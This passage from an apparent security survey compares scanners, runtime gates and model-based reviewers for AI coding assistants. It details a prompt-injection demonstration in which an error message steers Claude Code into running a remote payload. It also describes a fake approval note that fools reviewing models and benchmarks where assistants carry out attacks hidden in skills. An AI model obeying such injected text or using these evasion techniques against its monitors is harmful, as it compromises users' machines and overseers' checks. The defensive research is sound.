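Monitors also can't compare the current run with other possible runs. A program's output reveals information about a password if a different password would have changed the output, and a single run doesn't show that. Monitors like Tether instead enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless messages.

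In theory, monitors can enforce more rules than scanners. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor could run any scan itself when the program loads. It can also enforce rules that no scanner can decide, such as the one about the customer database, by blocking the delete command when the program issues it. But a scanner finishes before the program starts, while a monitor may not find a violation until late in a run, when someone has to undo half-finished work.

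### What this means for assistants

Ray shows that the same limit applies to a gate that checks an assistant's actions against fixed rules. The gate can enforce a spending cap or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. But many useful rules depend on judgement, such as whether a message contains personal data, and a reviewing model sometimes judges wrongly.

Its misses add up over a long run. If a share q of the actions is harmful, the reviewer misses a share β of those, and each action is independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through in H actions is:

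1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

A reviewer that seems good enough for an afternoon's work may miss too much when an agent runs all month. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic measured for its own reviewer, the chance that it misses at least one is about 16% over 1,000 actions and 57% over 5,000.

Blocking an action also changes what the assistant does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks with planted attacks, and 45 attacks succeeded without a gate. A strict gate reduced this to four, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of actions and let 30 attacks succeed, but the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

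Ray then compared runs of the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Because a refusal can change what the agent does next, a company has to test a gate on live runs to learn how well it will perform, rather than apply it to logs of old sessions.

### A repository whose harmful part arrived later

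Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated an attack that a build-time check could not fully inspect, because the harmful part arrived only during the run. They work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding AI security flaws, which also sells a scanner. In outline, the demonstration of June 2026 went like this:

1. A developer asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running.
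2. Claude Code followed the project's ordinary set-up notes and met an error message, which named a command that would fix the problem.
3. Claude Code ran the command, as many developers would have done.
4. The command fetched some text from an internet record that the attacker controlled, and executed it. The attacker then had remote control of the machine with the developer's privileges.

The terminal showed only that the set-up had succeeded. The attacker could also change the record at any time without touching the repository, so the record could be harmless when someone reviewed the project.

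The error message mattered because it came when the model was looking for a fix. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of agents that repair their own programs. The harness returns error messages to the model word for word, so anyone who can write an error message can influence the model's next step.

Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes the payload as invisible to code review and static analysis. That is true of the payload, but the repository also contained a script that executed whatever text it received. A scanner can have a rule against that pattern. The rule would also flag many legitimate installers, so someone would have to decide which scripts to allow without knowing what they would fetch on a given day.

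Several runtime controls could still have acted:

- **A network limit** could have blocked the fetch or the connection to the attacker. The text arrived through a name lookup, the request a computer makes to find a server's address. A limit that covers only web traffic might let that through, but could still block the remote control that followed.
- **A file boundary, with credentials kept outside it**, would have left the attacker with much less to steal or damage.
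- **A trial run**, like the one Caper uses, has no network access, so the payload would not have arrived. The attempt to contact an unfamiliar address would still have been a reason to refuse the command.
- **Monitoring software** might have recognised the remote connection, perhaps in time for the developer to cancel some keys.

An approval prompt would not have helped much, because the command looked routine. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that assistants show everything a set-up command will execute, including the text it fetches. This works only if the harness runs the exact copy it displayed. If the harness fetches the text again, the attacker can supply different text.

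The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

### A flaw that does its harm after release

The order page described earlier, with its missing permission check, has the opposite problem. To write the page, the assistant edits a file inside the project and runs tests that pass. It reads no secrets, contacts no outside server and deletes nothing, so a sandbox or network limit would not stop it, and the log records an ordinary edit.

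The harm comes months later, when one customer reads another's orders. By then the code is running on the company's server, outside the assistant's harness. The theoretical advantage of monitors doesn't help here, because the monitor watched the assistant while it ran, and the harm happens when the application runs.

Agents are also less likely to reject code with subtle bugs than risky operating-system actions, according to a benchmark Rashidi cites, which covered more than 4,000 cases and 19 models.

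A runtime control can block the assistant from merging unreviewed changes. This restriction is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but it guarantees only that a review took place. A person, a scan or a test still has to find the missing permission check. After release, the application's monitoring might flag a customer who opens thousands of orders, but would probably miss one who opens two.

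### AgentTrap: the same skills scanned and then run

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, May 2026) tested scanners on a set of malicious skills and then had assistants use the same skills. The benchmark has 91 tasks with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. In each task, the user asks for something ordinary, such as editing a document or setting up an MCP server. Ten of the malicious skills came from the ClawHub marketplace, and the team made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills. The tests used fake credentials and servers, and the team decided in advance what evidence would count as a successful attack.

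| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 91) | Harmless skills flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, fixed rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, fixed rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| The team's own language-model judge | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal detected none of these attacks. It mainly recognises known malicious files and patterns, and most of the attacks were new and many were in plain English. We can't infer much from this result about how well it finds ordinary malware, but it shows that a clean VirusTotal scan is almost no evidence that a skill is safe.

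The best existing scanner missed 41 of the 91 malicious skills. The team's judge, which uses GPT-5.4-mini, missed only 11. But the team based the judge's instructions partly on expert analysis of likely skill attacks, and used similar expertise to design the attacks in the test. The judge may therefore do worse on attacks from other people. Its false alarm rate of 4% is also uncertain because the test included only 50 harmless skills. The true rate could be from under 1% to about 14%.

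The team then ran the tasks, first with a minimal set of tools and then inside a full harness.

| Model | Harness | Attack succeeded | Assistant blocked or refused it | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minimal tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Minimal tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
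| GPT-5.4-mini | Minimal tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex | 64 | 2 | 25 |

The other outcomes are mostly runs in which the attack never started, left no evidence or gave an unclear result. They explain why attacks succeeded more often in the full harnesses. With minimal tools, Sonnet 4.6 often never reached the malicious part of the skill. In Claude Code it nearly always did, and then either stopped or went along with the attack. Attacks may therefore succeed less often against an assistant because it is less capable rather than safer.

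Assistants were relatively good at noticing hidden text and planted instructions. They did worst when the harmful step looked like normal setup, such as changing a configuration or connecting a service. Often the assistant completed both the user's task and the attack, so the user would have received the document they asked for and had little reason to suspect anything.

On this benchmark, a good scan protected better than relying on the assistant to notice the attack. The team's judge missed 11 malicious skills, while 33 attacks succeeded against the most resistant of the full harnesses tested. This doesn't show that scanning is better than runtime control in general, because AgentTrap replaced each harness's way of running commands with its own. The results therefore measure how well the model and harness recognised attacks, not how well the products' sandboxes contained them. Newer models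 have also replaced most of those tested.

A company can also run a skill in a sandbox before allowing staff to install it. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) works out what a skill can do, generates tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour, and judges the skill by what happens. In a test on 100 skills, this method found malicious ones more reliably than the static scanners it was compared with, especially when the attack was hidden or depended on context. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) combines trial runs with static analysis, partly because a scanner that judges each finding separately can miss an attack spread over several files.

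A trial run only predicts how a skill will behave, because a skill can behave well in every trial and still do harm on an input that nobody tried. Hamlen and colleagues include in static analysis any test that runs a program for a limited time and then gives a verdict.

### The gap between checking and using

Anything that passes a check can change before someone uses it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, an assistant reads a script and finds it harmless, but another program replaces the script in the two seconds before the assistant runs it.

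Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such openings in 66 simulated office tasks, such as banking and email. In 56 of them, the agent read something and later acted as if it had not changed. This counts opportunities for an attack, not attacks. The researchers tried three defences:

- **Rewording the user's request** to discourage such plans barely helped. The number of plans with an opening fell from 55 to 53.
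- **A monitor that looked for risky pairs of actions** found only 14% of the openings in the agent's own plans, because it used the tools' descriptions and ignored the user's request.
- **Joining the check and the action into one operation** shortened the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to process the first result before requesting the next action.

In the runs the agent carried out, the three defences together reduced the share with an opening for attack from 12% to 8%. The shorter gap is the more useful result, although a patient attacker may need to hit it only once.

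Rashidi finds the same pattern in permissions, file reads and tool registrations, where a system checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. This can leave the system exposed long after installation, as happened with the web page behind AIR's skill.

Something checked before a run can change before it is used. For files, a verified pin prevents this. A remote service can't be pinned in the same way, so the harness has to check each response or limit the harm a bad one could cause. A sandbox largely avoids the problem because the operating system applies its limits when a command opens a file or makes a connection.

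### What two imperfect checks achieve together

Suppose a harmful action gets through only if a scanner and a reviewer both miss it. The best existing scanner in AgentTrap missed 45% of malicious skills, and Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real oversteps. Multiplying the two rates gives about 8%. They come from different kinds of harm, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any product.

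Multiplying is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to miss an attack that the scanner also missed. Without that assumption, Ray's appendix gives only a range for two miss rates a and b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share missed by both ≤ min(a, b)

For 45% and 17%, the share of attacks that get past both checks is between 0 and 17%. At 0, the reviewer catches everything the scanner misses. At 17%, every attack that gets past the reviewer also gets past the scanner, so the scanner adds no protection.

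Misses often go together simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. In this invented example, half the attacks are obvious and half are well disguised, and the two checks are independent within each half:

| Attacks | Scanner misses | Reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious half | 10% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Disguised half | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| All | 45% | 17% | 12.2% |

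The overall miss rates are the same as before, but about 12% of attacks get through instead of 8%.

Language models can also share weaknesses. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action to the text that 11 reviewing models received. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of them. One such note could get an attack past both a scanner and a reviewer if both rely on language models. An attacker who can test an attack against both checks will also keep whichever version passes both.

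Scanners seem to differ in what they look for. Taneja and Weber cite figures from OpenClaw, whose skills ClawHub distributes, for three scanners and 67,453 skill versions. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had been flagged by only one of the three scanners. But nobody had confirmed that most of these were malicious. The scanners may have caught different attacks or raised different false alarms, so the low overlap doesn't show that their misses are independent.

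The best way to measure how many attacks get past both kinds of check is to run both on the same attacks. In AgentTrap, the team's judge missed 11 skills, and 33 attacks succeeded against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. If the misses were independent, about four attacks would have got past both, but with these totals the actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 11.

Until such counts exist, it is safer to combine checks that fail for different reasons. A persuasive note may fool two language models, but it has no effect on a network rule that compares an address with a list.

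### Which stage can act on which harm

In the table, "prevent" means a well-configured control can stop the harm before it happens, and "detect" means it can raise an alarm, possibly too late. "Record" means it only leaves evidence for an investigator.

| Harm | Build-time check | Runtime control |
|---|---|---|
| A password in committed code | **Prevent:** a scan blocks the push if it recognises the format | **Record:** the log shows an ordinary edit |
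| A malicious instruction in a skill | **Prevent:** a scan or trial run before installation, with many misses | **Prevent:** a sandbox blocks effects outside its limits |
| A plugin that changes after review | **Prevent:** the assistant verifies the pinned version when it arrives | **Detect:** monitoring flags unusual behaviour |
| A remote service that turns hostile after approval | None: the check came too early | **Prevent** some harm by limiting the data the service receives, otherwise **record** |
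| A harmful payload fetched during the run | **Detect:** a scan can flag code that runs fetched text, but can't judge the text | **Prevent:** a network limit blocks the fetch or the attacker's connection |
| The wrong database deleted by mistake | None: the model chooses the command later | **Prevent:** the assistant's credentials don't allow deletion |
| Credentials sent out at a deceived user's request | None: there is no faulty code to scan | **Prevent:** a file boundary or network limit |
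| Secrets sent to the model provider as context | None: a repository scan doesn't cover the prompt | **Prevent:** file limits that also cover the assistant's reading tools, otherwise **record** |
| A safety check turned off and never restored | None, unless the change is in code that someone reviews | **Prevent** by refusing the first step, or **detect** when a deadline passes |
| A missing permission check in released code | **Prevent:** a review or test, if someone has stated the rule | **Record:** the log shows who wrote the code and when |
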